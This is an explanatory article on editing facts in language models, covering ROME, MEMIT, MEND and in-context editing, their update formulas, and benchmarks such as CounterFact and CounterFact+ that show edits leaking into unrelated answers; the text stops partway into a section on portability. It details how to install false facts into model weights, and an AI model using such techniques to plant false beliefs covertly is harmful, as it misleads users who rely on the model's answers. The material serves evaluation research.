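# Side effects and fragility of edited language models: what extended benchmarks show

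## Model edits and the standard way to score them

Model editing changes a single fact, or a chosen batch of facts, in a trained language model without retraining it. Such a model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text. What it can state about the world, such as which city a museum is in, depends on its weights, the numbers set during training. The first editing methods appeared around 2020, and by 2022 the best scored close to 100 percent on the usual test of success. From 2023 on, broader test suites showed that the same edits also disturbed unrelated answers, and that the new fact often failed to appear in answers to reworded questions or questions about related facts. Those suites build on a scoring method developed in 2021 and 2022.

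### What an edit is

Researchers write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, for example (Louvre, located in, Paris). An edit replaces the object o with a new object o*. *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) uses the notation (Louvre, located in, Paris → Rome) for an edit that changes the museum's location to Rome. Researchers call this a counterfactual edit because the new fact is false. A false fact makes a clean test because the training text gave the model no reason to answer "Rome", so if it does so after the edit, the edit must be the cause.

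The practical reason to edit a model is that facts go out of date. In *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) give the example of a model from 2019 that still assigns a higher probability to Theresa May than to Boris Johnson as prime minister of the United Kingdom. Retraining a large model for every change costs too much. Fine-tuning it on the new facts costs less but still takes a lot of computation, and Wang and colleagues warn that it can erase unrelated knowledge.

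*Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) defines an editing scope as the set of inputs whose answers an edit should change. The edited model should give the new answer for inputs inside the scope and the same answer as before for all others. If an edit changes the Louvre's location to Rome, "Where is the Louvre?" is inside the scope and a question about the Musée d'Orsay is outside it. The definition doesn't settle whether the scope also includes related questions, such as where the *Mona Lisa* is, so whoever builds the benchmark has to decide.

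### Five ways to install a fact

The simplest method is fine-tuning, which continues ordinary training on the one new sentence until the model completes it as desired. This tends to overfit on a single example. To limit overfitting, the usual baseline, FT-L, trains only one layer and, after each step, clamps every weight to within a small distance of its original value. This is the setup in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022).

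MEND, the method of Mitchell and colleagues, edits a model with a small auxiliary network. Fine-tuning on a new fact produces a gradient, which specifies how far and in which direction each weight should move, and the auxiliary network turns this gradient into a better-targeted weight change. Mitchell and colleagues train the network by penalizing it when the edited model fails to give the new answer to a rephrased question, and when the edited model's output on a random unrelated question differs from the original model's. They measure this difference by KL divergence, which indicates how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when the two are identical. Transforming the gradient is practical because the gradient from one token in one layer is the product of two vectors, so for a d × d matrix the network handles about 2d numbers instead of d².

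Locate-then-edit methods don't use a learned editor. They first find the layers in which a model seems to retrieve a fact, then calculate a weight change for those layers. The best known is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), from the same paper by Meng and colleagues, who searched for these layers in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They added noise to the subject of a factual prompt until the right answer became unlikely, then restored the model's internal states one at a time to see which ones raised the answer's probability. Across 1,000 facts, states in the middle layers at the last token of the subject had a strong effect. There, the feed-forward modules, which process each token separately, had a peak effect of 6.6 percentage points on the probability of the right answer, compared with 1.6 for the attention modules, which carry information between tokens.

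ROME installs one fact in one layer. Its successor MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) presented in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, spreads the change over several layers and can install thousands of facts at once. It edits six layers of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

In-context editing does not change the model's weights. *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) defines it as placing an editing prompt before the question so that the model's output changes from o to o*. In IKE, the standard version, that prompt includes three types of worked examples, which *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) lists as copy (repeat the new fact), update (give the new answer to a rephrased question) and retain (leave a similar but different fact unchanged). The method resembles retrieval-augmented generation,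 where a system looks up documents and adds them to the prompt. According to *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), retrieval is meant to supplement what the model can recall, while in-context editing has to override one particular fact and preserve the rest.

### The ROME update

ROME's formula shows where side effects and fragile edits can come from. A feed-forward module contains two matrices. The first, followed by a nonlinear function, turns the state of a token into a vector k. The second, W, turns k into the output Wk, which the model adds to the token's running state. Meng and colleagues treat W as a key-value store, where k is the key and Wk is the value stored under it. At the last token of "Louvre", the key represents the subject and the value holds its properties.

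The method first computes the subject's key, k*. It runs the model on short random texts that end in the subject's name, reads off k at the name's last token, and averages the results. The random texts help the edit hold in different contexts. Without them, the overall score on GPT-2 XL fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

The next step is to find the new value v*, still without changing any weights. Gradient descent searches for an output vector that makes "Rome" the likely continuation of the prompt when it replaces the module's own output. A second term in the objective keeps the model's continuations of "Louvre is a" close to the old ones, so that the model still describes the Louvre as a museum.

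Then W has to change. Let the columns of K be the keys already in the store and the columns of V their values. The new matrix Ŵ should fit the old pairs as well as possible and the new pair exactly:

minimize ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk* = v*

Write C for KKᵀ, a matrix that records how the existing keys spread over the possible directions. Since W is by assumption the best fit to the old pairs, WC = VKᵀ. Solving the constrained problem with a Lagrange multiplier Λ gives ŴC = VKᵀ + Λ(k*)ᵀ. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λ(k*)ᵀ, and hence

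Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*

The added term is a column times a row, which makes it a rank-one matrix and gives the method its name. The keys stored during training are unknown, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from 100,000 vectors collected by running the model on Wikipedia text.

### What the update does to every other input

The changed matrix acts on every token that passes through the layer, and the formula gives the size of the disturbance. Apply Ŵ and W to an arbitrary key k and subtract:

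Ŵk − Wk = a(k) · (v* − Wk*), where a(k) = (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*

The edit applies the same push to every key, the one that moves the Louvre from Paris to Rome, scaled by a single number a(k). This factor is 1 at k*. It is 0 when k is orthogonal to k* after weighting by C⁻¹, so the edit changes nothing for that key. A factor between 0 and 1 applies part of the push, and the factor can also be negative or greater than 1. *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) derives a closely related coefficient, a normalized dot product of two keys after a rescaling that evens out their spread. Lossless editing would require that coefficient to be zero.

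A small example with invented numbers shows how the factor works. Suppose keys have two coordinates and the stored keys vary more along the first than the second, so that C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the Louvre's key is k* = (2, 1), then C⁻¹k* = (0.5, 1), the denominator is 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 2, and the factor for a key (x, y) is (0.5x + y) / 2. The output has two numbers, the strength of "Paris" and the strength of "Rome". Before the edit, every key in the table yields (1, 0), which is only Paris. The edit's target output for the Louvre's key is v* = (0, 1), which is only Rome.

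| Input | Key | Factor | Output after the edit (Paris, Rome) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Louvre, prompt used for the edit | (2, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) |
| Louvre, reworded question | (2, −0.2) | 0.4 | (0.6, 0.4) |
| Musée d'Orsay | (2, 0.6) | 0.8 | (0.2, 0.8) |
| Notre-Dame | (2, −1) | 0 | (1, 0) |

The edited model now places the Musée d'Orsay in Rome along with the Louvre. This is a specificity failure, in which an unrelated input has a high factor. The model still favours Paris when the question about the Louvre is reworded, which is a robustness failure, in which a paraphrase has a low factor. Notre-Dame shows the effect of C. Its key is fairly similar to the Louvre's by the ordinary dot product (0.6, compared with 1 for the Louvre itself). Weighting by C⁻¹ discounts the first coordinate, along which all the stored keys vary a lot, and the similarity drops to zero.

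GPT models process text from left to right, so the key at the last token of the subject depends only on the words up to that token. "The Louvre is located in" and "The Louvre stands in the city of" therefore produce the same key and get the same push. A rewording can lower the factor only if it puts other words before the subject or names the subject differently. "The Louvre first opened in" also gets the push at full strength, although it concerns a different fact. The second term in the search for v* is meant to limit the harm in such cases, but it does not always succeed. After an edit that credited the video game Sonic Drift 2 to Microsoft, Meng and colleagues saw GPT-2 XL describe the game as a standard for Microsoft Office, an error they call essence drift.

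The factor describes one module in one layer. Later layers may absorb or amplify a push of 0.4, so a high or low factor makes a failure likely but not certain.

MEMIT allows the new pair to fit approximately rather than exactly. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that ROME and MEMIT both aim to preserve old associations while memorizing new ones, but ROME imposes an equality on the new ones, whereas MEMIT minimizes a squared error over old and new pairs together. For a single fact in a single layer, the factor at k* under MEMIT is q / (1 + q), where q is the denominator above. In the example, that is 2/3 instead of 1, and the next layer makes up part of the difference. MEMIT's objective has a simple solution for thousands of facts at once, but the looser fit may have a drawback. In the MEMIT paper, Meng and colleagues found that for small numbers of edits ROME held up better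 under rephrasing, with slightly lower specificity, and they attributed this to ROME's hard constraint.

### zsRE

The older of the two standard test sets is zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), a question-answering dataset from 2017 that editing researchers later adopted. One record pairs a question about the year the Panzer 58 tank entered service with the answer 1958. It also contains a rephrased version of the question ("What year was the date for the launch of the Panzer 58?") and an unrelated question about the date the Wave Hill walk-off ended. The rephrasings are awkward because they come from backtranslation, which means machine-translating a question into another language and back.

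The scores are accuracies. Efficacy is the share of edits for which the new object is the model's most probable answer to the question used for the edit. The paraphrase score is the same share, measured on a rephrased version of that question. Specificity is the share of unrelated questions that the edited model answers correctly.

These definitions don't specify how to score answers longer than one token. A tester can let the model write its whole answer and compare it with the target, or use teacher forcing, which scores the answer token by token and gives the model the correct earlier tokens before each prediction. If the target is "New York City" and the model would begin its own answer with "Boston", then under teacher forcing it misses "New" but is then given "New" and "New York", which make "York" and "City" easy to predict. It gets two tokens out of three right for an answer it would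 not have produced on its own.

Meng and colleagues themselves pointed out that the specificity score of zsRE barely distinguishes one editing method from another. GPT-2 XL answered 24.2 percent of the unrelated questions correctly before any edit, and between 23.2 and 24.9 percent after editing with seven different methods or variants. The questions are drawn at random from a huge range of facts, so they rarely concern subjects close to the edited one, where damage is most likely.

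### CounterFact

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact to test those neighbors. It has 21,919 records, each with a false fact to install. They used false facts because Hase and colleagues had complained in 2021 that existing benchmarks often tested new answers to which the model already assigned a high probability. In most CounterFact records, the model initially assigns the new object a lower probability than the true one.

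To find neighbors, they searched Wikidata, a public database of facts, for other subjects that share the true object under the same relation. For an edit to the Eiffel Tower's location these could include the Louvre and the Champs-Élysées. The reasoning was that such subjects lie close to the edited one in the model's internal space, and so are the most exposed to a linear update. In terms of the factor a(k), the test looks where high values are most likely. Record 1067, which moves a Turkish university to Scotland, reads in full:

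| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Edit | (Gazi University, headquarters, Ankara → Glasgow) |
| Prompt used for the edit | "The headquarters of Gazi University is in" |
| Paraphrase prompts (2) | "The headquarter of Gazi University is located in"; "Gazi University is headquartered in" |
| Neighborhood prompts (10) | "… is headquartered in": Agricultural Bank, Turkish Historical Society, Gençlerbirliği S.K. |
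| | "The headquarters of … is in": National Intelligence Organization, Agricultural Bank |
| | "The headquarter of … is located in": Turkish Red Crescent, TRT Haber |
| | "The headquarter of … is in": MKE Ankaragücü |
| | "… is based in": TRT Avaz |
| | "…'s headquarters are in": AnadoluJet |
| Generation prompts (10, with repeats) | "One can get to Gazi University's headquarters by navigating" (3 times) |
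| | "Gazi University's headquarters is surrounded by" (3 times) |
| | "The headquarters of Gazi University is surrounded by restaurants including" (4 times) |

Three scores summarize the result. Each compares the probabilities of just two words, here "Glasgow" and "Ankara":

- The efficacy score (ES) is the share of edits after which the new object is more probable than the true one on the prompt used for the edit.
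- The paraphrase score (PS) is the same share on the paraphrase prompts.
- The neighborhood score (NS) is the share of neighborhood prompts on which the true object is still more probable than the new one.

These tests are easier to pass than zsRE's accuracy tests, because neither word has to be the model's answer. A model that would place the Turkish Red Crescent in Istanbul passes the neighborhood test as long as it rates Ankara as more likely than Glasgow. The generation prompts partly make up for this weakness. Meng and colleagues let the model continue them, then measure how repetitive the text is and how closely its vocabulary matches that of Wikipedia articles about subjects that really have the new property.

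A single overall score S combines the three as their harmonic mean:

S = 3 / (1/ES + 1/PS + 1/NS)

The harmonic mean is pulled toward the lowest of its parts. Unrestrained fine-tuning of GPT-J reached an efficacy of 100, a paraphrase score of 96.6 and a neighborhood score of 10.3. The ordinary average of these scores is 69, while the harmonic mean is 25.5. A method therefore cannot make up for a very low neighborhood score with perfect efficacy. Weighting the three parts equally is a convention, though, and may not suit every use of an edited model.

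### The results of 2022

The table gives the figures that established ROME's reputation, which Meng and colleagues obtained on 7,500 CounterFact records for GPT-2 XL and 2,000 for GPT-J. The figures are now of historical interest, because the models date from 2019 and 2021 and results from later suites cast doubt on them.

| Model and method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighborhood | Harmonic mean |
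|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| FT-L | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 | 23.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 | 25.5 |
| FT-L | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 | 68.7 |
| MEND | 97.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 | 63.2 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 91.5 |

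All the methods score at least 97 on efficacy, so they differ mainly in their paraphrase and neighborhood scores. Fine-tuning carried the new object over to both paraphrases and neighbors. FT-L left most neighbors unchanged but failed on about half of the paraphrases. Only ROME did well on both measures. Its neighborhood scores were 75.4 on GPT-2 XL and 78.9 on GPT-J, only 2.7 and 4.1 points below those of the unedited models, which preferred the wrong object on about a fifth of these prompts.

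Fifteen volunteers compared texts from models edited with ROME and with FT-L for 50 false facts. They were 1.8 times as likely to judge the ROME text more consistent with the new fact, but they also found it somewhat less fluent, a loss that the automatic repetition measure had not shown.

For MEMIT, Meng and colleagues installed 10,000 CounterFact edits in GPT-J and measured an efficacy of 98.9, a paraphrase score of 88.6 and a neighborhood score of 73.7, compared with a neighborhood score of 83.5 for the unedited model. After they applied ROME 10,000 times in a row, it scored about 50 on all three measures, roughly what choosing at random between the two objects would give. A fine-tuned baseline scored higher than ROME, with an efficacy of 99.4 and a harmonic mean of 67.6. But its measure of text variety fell from 622 to 294, which Meng and colleagues call a complete failure of generation,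 so a model can evidently rank two objects correctly after it has lost the ability to write a sentence.

Scores reported under the same names do not always match across papers. Yao and colleagues reran the main methods on CounterFact with GPT-J and counted an unrelated input as a success if the edited model's prediction matched the unedited model's, whether or not that prediction was true. By this measure, ROME scored 93.6 and MEMIT 97.2. Their FT-L scored 1.0, while the method called FT-L in the table above has a neighborhood score of 78.6. Part of the difference is that they use "FT-L" to mean fine-tuning at the layer that ROME edits.

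Yao and colleagues also tested in-context editing, which installed the new fact 99.6 percent of the time but left only 35.6 percent of unrelated predictions unchanged. *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* reports that the inventors of IKE found it less prone to spill over than other methods, but the paper's own test on zsRE with the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 gave a specificity of only 64 percent. Yao and colleagues suspect that the prompt causes the spillover, because it precedes every question and so the word "Rome" is already in the text when someone asks about another museum. The standard tests of weight edits did not put the edit sentence before the question. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) added it before CounterFact's neighborhood prompts and found failures that the plain prompts had missed.

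## CounterFact+: unrelated facts tested with the edit in the prompt

The idea of putting the edit into the prompt began at a 48-hour contest on interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. Alignment Jam (2022), a series of AI safety hackathons, held the contest from 11 to 13 November. Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier, Oscar Persson and Jochem Hölscher looked for side effects of ROME. They edited a model to place the Louvre in Rome, then gave it the text "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from", and the model continued with "Rome".

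In their summary in *Results from the interpretability hackathon*, they call such an association a "loud fact". Any mention of the Louvre makes the model bring up Rome, even in answer to an unrelated question. Fine-tuning seemed to cause the same problem, but more rarely. Neel Nanda, one of the judges, thought they had found a gap in the ROME paper's metrics, though he considered those metrics better than other papers'.

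Hoelscher-Obermaier and four co-authors turned the project into *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, which introduced a harder specificity test, CounterFact+. Their opening example uses GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters) after the same ROME edit. Mentioning the Louvre in the prompt made the model complete "Obama was born in" with "Rome". Words related to Rome, such as "Vatican", also scored higher, and the model's top word scored much higher than before the edit. The edit had therefore done more than replace "Paris" with "Rome" where the question called for it.

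### The subject's name as trigger

Jacques Thibodeau had seen related behavior in the summer of 2022, mostly in GPT-2, and described it in the forum post *But is it really in Rome* (2022). One of his ROME edits changed the native language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. The model then answered English whenever the prompt contained her name. When he asked for the mother tongue of the lead actress in *The Earrings of Madame de*, one of her films, it still answered French.

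After another edit, which changed the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome, the model completed the prompt "The famous tower in Paris is called the" with "Eiffel Tower. It's in Rome." An unedited model would also write "Eiffel Tower" there. The edit took effect only after the model had written the tower's name itself.

The factor a(k) from the ROME formula explains this. In "The Louvre is cool. Obama was born in", the edited layer computes a separate key for each token. The factor for Obama's key may well be near 0. But the key at "Louvre" is close to k*, so the module writes nearly the full push toward Rome into that token's state before the model reaches the question. In Thibodeau's account of ordinary recall, feed-forward modules write out many properties of a subject at its name, and attention modules at the end of the prompt later select the one needed to answer the question.

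How much of the push reaches the answer therefore depends on how strongly the final token attends to the subject's name. Let αᵢ be the attention weight that the final token gives to token i. A rough estimate, which ignores what the attention heads and later layers do to the vector on its way, is

disturbance at the final token ≈ (Σᵢ αᵢ · a(kᵢ)) · (v* − Wk*)

In the invented ROME example from earlier, Notre-Dame had a factor of 0, so the edit didn't affect a plain question about its location. If "The Louvre is in Rome." comes before that question, and the final token gives "Louvre" an attention weight of 0.3, then the Louvre's factor of 1 brings 0.3 × 1, or almost a third, of the push into the question about Notre-Dame. CounterFact's neighborhood prompts don't contain the edited subject, so they can detect only the part of the push that reaches other subjects because their keys are similar.

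ROME's search for v* does little to prevent this. Its objective includes no text in which a question about something else follows a mention of the Louvre, so nothing in it penalizes a vector that brings up Rome in any context.

The search also gives the new fact a far higher probability than ordinary facts have. In *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that after a ROME edit, GPT-J gave the new object an average probability of 99.4 percent on the prompt used for the edit. The unedited model gave the true objects on neighborhood prompts an average of 6.2 percent. Thibodeau found that GPT-2 mentioned Rome much more often after the edit than it had mentioned Paris before. The pattern was less clear when he tried other cities, so the size of this effect may depend on the edit's new object.

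### How CounterFact+ changes the prompts

CounterFact+ keeps the records and neighborhood prompts of CounterFact and puts a sentence stating the edit in front of each prompt. The first record in CounterFact changes Danielle Darrieux's native language from French to English, and its ten neighborhood prompts concern other native speakers of French. One of these prompts, "The native language of Montesquieu is", becomes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The right answer is still French. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues call the benchmark dynamic because its prompts depend on the edit under test.

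Unlike "Louvre is cool", the added sentence contains the new object as well as the subject. A model can therefore fail because Darrieux's name triggers the edit or because it copies "English" from the sentence before, which an unedited model could also do. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues suspect that some copying occurs and attribute it to recency bias, a tendency to repeat what came late in the prompt. A neutral sentence about Darrieux would have kept the new object out of the prompt, but the benchmark uses only one kind of prefix. Separating the two causes requires running the unedited model on the same prompts and comparing the results.

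Stating a new fact in front of a question is the simplest form of in-context editing, so the unedited model's score on CounterFact+ also measures that method's specificity.

CounterFact+ can be confused with "CounterFactPlus", the name that *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) gives to a set of multi-hop questions from Yao and colleagues.

### Three measures of disturbance

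Write P for the probabilities that the unedited model gives to the next token and P* for those of the edited model. As before, o is the true object and o* the new one. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues report three measures:

- The neighborhood score (NS) is, as before, the share of prompts with P*(o) > P*(o*).
- The neighborhood magnitude (NM) is the average of P*(o) − P*(o*) over those prompts.
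- The neighborhood KL divergence (NKL) is the average over those prompts of Σ P(w) log(P(w) / P*(w)), where the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary.

The first two measures come from Meng and colleagues, and the third is new. Wang, Tang and colleagues use "neighborhood magnitude" for the true object's probability alone, so their figures under that name are not comparable. The next table uses invented probabilities for the prompt "The Musée d'Orsay is in" to show how the measures can disagree. It treats all words except the three named as a single item.

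| | Paris | Rome | Vatican | Other words | NS test | P*(o) − P*(o*) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.25 | pass | 0.50 | 0 |
| After edit A | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 | pass | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| After edit B | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.05 | pass | 0.50 | 0.32 |

Edit A triples the probability of Rome, but Paris remains more probable, so the neighborhood score misses the damage and only the other two measures detect it. Edit B leaves the probabilities of Paris and Rome unchanged but shifts probability to "Vatican", which only the KL divergence detects.

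Thibodeau found a real case similar to edit A. He edited GPT-2 to give cheese a false origin, and the probability of "milk" also fell for cheddar, feta and gouda. "Milk" was still more likely than the false answer for those cheeses, so a test that only checks which of the two is more likely would have shown no side effect.

Another advantage of the KL divergence on CounterFact+ is that it compares the edited and unedited models on the same prompt, including the prefix. The baseline therefore already includes the prefix's effect on the unedited model, whereas the neighborhood score needs a separate correction for it.

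### Scores before and after the correction

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues tested FT-L and ROME on GPT-2 medium, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and MEMIT on the two larger models. They made one edit at a time, even with MEMIT. The table shows each neighborhood score beside its difference from the unedited model's score on the same prompts.

| Model and method | CounterFact | Gap | CounterFact+ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
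| GPT-2 medium, unedited | 0.75 | | 0.46 | |
| FT-L | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| ROME | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 0.78 | | 0.52 | |
| FT-L | 0.71 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| ROME | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| MEMIT | 0.77 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 0.83 | | 0.63 | |
| FT-L | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| ROME | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| MEMIT | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.23 |

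On the standard prompts, a ROME edit lowers GPT-J's score by 0.04. Putting the edit sentence in front of the prompts lowers the edited model's score from 0.79 to 0.33, which means it prefers the new object on two thirds of them. That drop overstates the effect of the edit, because the unedited model also loses 0.20 when the sentence is added. With the sentence added, the gap between the unedited and edited models grows from 0.04 to 0.30 for ROME, from 0.01 to 0.23 for MEMIT, and from 0.04 to 0.09 for FT-L.

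Subtraction is a rough correction because it assumes that the prefix makes an edited model fail as many additional prompts as an unedited one, and the effects of the prefix and the edit may reinforce each other. Dividing each edited score by the unedited score ranks the methods in the same order. On CounterFact+, GPT-J keeps 86 percent of its unedited score after FT-L, 63 percent after MEMIT and 52 percent after ROME. Chance is not a plausible explanation for these differences, since the 99 percent confidence intervals extend only about 0.006 to either side of each score.

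FT-L behaves differently on GPT-2 medium, where its gap is 0.23 on the standard test and 0.25 on CounterFact+, so the standard test already showed nearly all the damage. FT-L doesn't tie its weight change to the subject's key as ROME does, which may be why the subject's name matters less. On the two larger models, its gap roughly doubles with the prefix but stays smaller than those of ROME and MEMIT. This is partly because FT-L's edits are weak. They often fail on paraphrases, and such an edit also affects other answers less. Zhang, Ye and colleagues consider FT-L's good side-effect scores less meaningful for this reason.

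The neighborhood magnitude is the average probability of the true object minus that of the new one. On GPT-2 XL edited with ROME, it falls from 0.04 on the standard prompts to −0.38 with the prefix, so the new object becomes more probable on average. On GPT-J, it falls from 0.05 to −0.12 with ROME and from 0.07 to −0.02 with MEMIT.

For the unedited GPT-J, the magnitude rises from 0.07 to 0.11 with the prefix, even though its neighborhood score falls. Results from EVOKE, a benchmark by Zhang, Ye and colleagues, help to explain this. EVOKE includes plain questions about other subjects and a "prefix distraction" test that puts the edited fact before an unrelated question. On the plain questions, the unedited GPT-J gave the true answer an average probability of 9.4 percent and the new object 0.3 percent. With the prefix, the averages were 17.1 and 4.6 percent. The prefix apparently indicates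 what kind of answer should follow, such as a language or a city, which makes the true answer more likely too. But it raises the new object's probability by a much larger factor, so the new object overtakes the true answer in some cases where the two were close.

After a ROME edit, the same two tests gave the new object an average probability of 2.5 percent without the prefix and 26.1 percent with it. Without the edit, the prefix raises the new object's probability to less than 5 percent, so most of the rise to 26.1 percent requires the edit.

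The KL divergence supports the same conclusion without any correction. On GPT-J, it increases from CounterFact to CounterFact+ by a factor of 1.6 for FT-L, 5 for ROME and 11 for MEMIT. MEMIT has the largest relative increase because its divergence on CounterFact is very low, and ROME's divergence on CounterFact+ is still nearly twice MEMIT's. On GPT-2 XL, MEMIT's divergence with the prefix is slightly lower than FT-L's, although FT-L has the better neighborhood score there.

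These ratios are more useful than the values themselves, which range from about 0.0000003 to 0.00003 and are too small to fit the formula. With ROME on GPT-2 XL, the magnitude on CounterFact+ is 0.46 lower than for the unedited model (−0.38 against 0.08). Pinsker's inequality implies that two distributions that differ by that much have a KL divergence of at least half of 0.46², or about 0.1, but the reported value is 0.000033. If the magnitude follows its definition, the published divergences must include some rescaling that the formula leaves out. They can be used to rank methods on one model, but not to measure the absolute size of the disturbance.

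### Repeats on other models and methods

Two later papers ran nearly the same test. Zhang, Ye and colleagues used their prefix-distraction questions and added MEND and unrestrained fine-tuning. Wang, Tang and colleagues combined CounterFact with a second set of false facts from Wikidata, for 1,683 in total. They added two models, Llama-3 (8 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion), and PMET, a later locate-then-edit method. Each score below is the percentage of prompts on which the model still gives the true object a higher probability than the new one when the edit sentence comes first.

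| Method | GPT-J, CounterFact+ | GPT-J, Zhang and colleagues | GPT-J, Wang and colleagues | Llama-3, Wang and colleagues | GPT-NeoX, Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 63 | 64.8 | 62.0 | 64.3 | 58.3 |
| Fine-tuning | | 4.6 | | | |
| FT-L | 54 | 56.3 | | | |
| MEND | | 29.4 | | | |
| ROME | 33 | 32.6 | 30.4 | 52.2 | 8.8 |
| MEMIT | 40 | 39.3 | 38.0 | 30.6 | 16.2 |
| PMET | | | 39.8 | 32.1 | 7.4 |

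On GPT-J, the three papers' scores for the same method differ by no more than about three points. The main discrepancy is on GPT-2 XL, where MEMIT scored 32 on CounterFact+ and 20.6 on the test of Zhang, Ye and colleagues. MEND and plain fine-tuning also fail, so the problem extends beyond methods that write a value under a subject's key. Plain fine-tuning scored only 9.7 on GPT-J even without the prefix.

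ROME and MEMIT rank in opposite orders on the other two models, GPT-J and Llama-3. MEMIT does better on GPT-J, possibly because of its looser fit. On Llama-3, ROME does better, scoring 12 points below the unedited model while MEMIT scores 34 points below. How much an edit affects unrelated facts evidently depends on the model and perhaps on the settings chosen for each method.

Larger models don't solve the problem. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues saw preliminary signs that specificity improved with size, since ROME's score on CounterFact+ rose from 0.11 on their smallest model to 0.33 on their largest, but they cautioned that the unedited models had improved too. GPT-NeoX, more than three times the size of GPT-J, has a gap of almost 50 points after a ROME edit, the widest for that method on any model in either paper.

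All of these models are small by 2026 standards, and the most recent, Llama-3, dates from 2024. Wang, Tang and colleagues also used single edits when they repeated the test. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues note that their benchmark does not cover dialogue or multi-turn conversation, and an edit sentence directly before a one-line question resembles neither. The test is still in use. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) uses EVOKE, including its prefix-distraction questions, to check whether a model has overfitted to an edit.

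### How attention carries the edit

Wang, Tang and colleagues also tested the edited model on prompts that gave it no new object to copy. The prompts were about a different property of the same subject, such as "The color of Eiffel Tower is" after an edit that moved the tower to New York. The unedited GPT-J rated the true answer above the edited object on 79.7 percent of these prompts, compared with 11.9 percent after editing with ROME and 25.8 percent after editing with MEMIT. The subject's name alone is therefore enough to trigger the edit, so copying can't fully explain the low scores on CounterFact+.

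To find out how the edit affected unrelated facts, they ran a ROME-edited GPT-J on prompts with the edit sentence in front and saved the outputs of its modules. They then ran the unedited model on the same prompts and inserted the saved outputs a few layers at a time to see which ones lowered the true object's probability. The edit itself lowered it by 5.26 percentage points. Feed-forward outputs from six consecutive layers reproduced up to 4.59 points of that drop, which is expected because ROME changes a feed-forward module. Attention outputs from the middle and upper layers reproduced up to 3.74 points, although ROME does not change the attention modules.

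The attention modules behaved differently because their input had changed. In the edited model, some heads (the separate units of an attention module) gave the last token of the subject much more weight than before. In the rough estimate above, the edit raises both a(k) and α at the subject's name. For the most affected heads, the increase in attention to the subject's last token had a correlation of 0.55 with the new object's probability. Because other causes could also have contributed, Wang, Tang and colleagues put the original model's attention weights back into ten consecutive layers of the edited model. With the best choice of layers, this cut the new object's probability by more than half, both on prompts with the edit sentence in front and on questions about the subject's other properties.

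The same paper uses this result to repair the edit by adding a penalty to the search for v*. The penalty applies to any head that attends to the subject more than any head in that layer did before the edit, and it grows with the KL divergence between the head's old and new attention weights. On GPT-J, this raised ROME's score with the edit sentence in front from 30.4 to 49.4, compared with 62.0 for the unedited model. The paraphrase score fell from 99.6 to 96.4. On GPT-NeoX, the penalty raised ROME's score from 8.8 to 35.0, but PMET's only from 7.4 to 11.6.

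## Portability, other tasks and other languages: two extensions from 2023

CounterFact+ detects edits that spread too far. An edit can also spread too little, changing the answers to the edited question and its close paraphrases but not to questions whose answers follow from the new fact. Yao and colleagues published tests for this failure in 2023, along with three further tests of specificity. In *Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2023), Wang, Liang and colleagues edited models in English and tested them in Chinese, and vice versa.

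### Three tests of portability

Yao and colleagues define portability as the edited model's accuracy on questions that depend on the new fact but are not simple paraphrases. They measure it in three ways:

- **Synonym.** The question gives the subject another name. After an edit to the place where table tennis originated, the test asks where ping-pong did. The synonyms come from Wikidata or, where it has none, from GPT-4.
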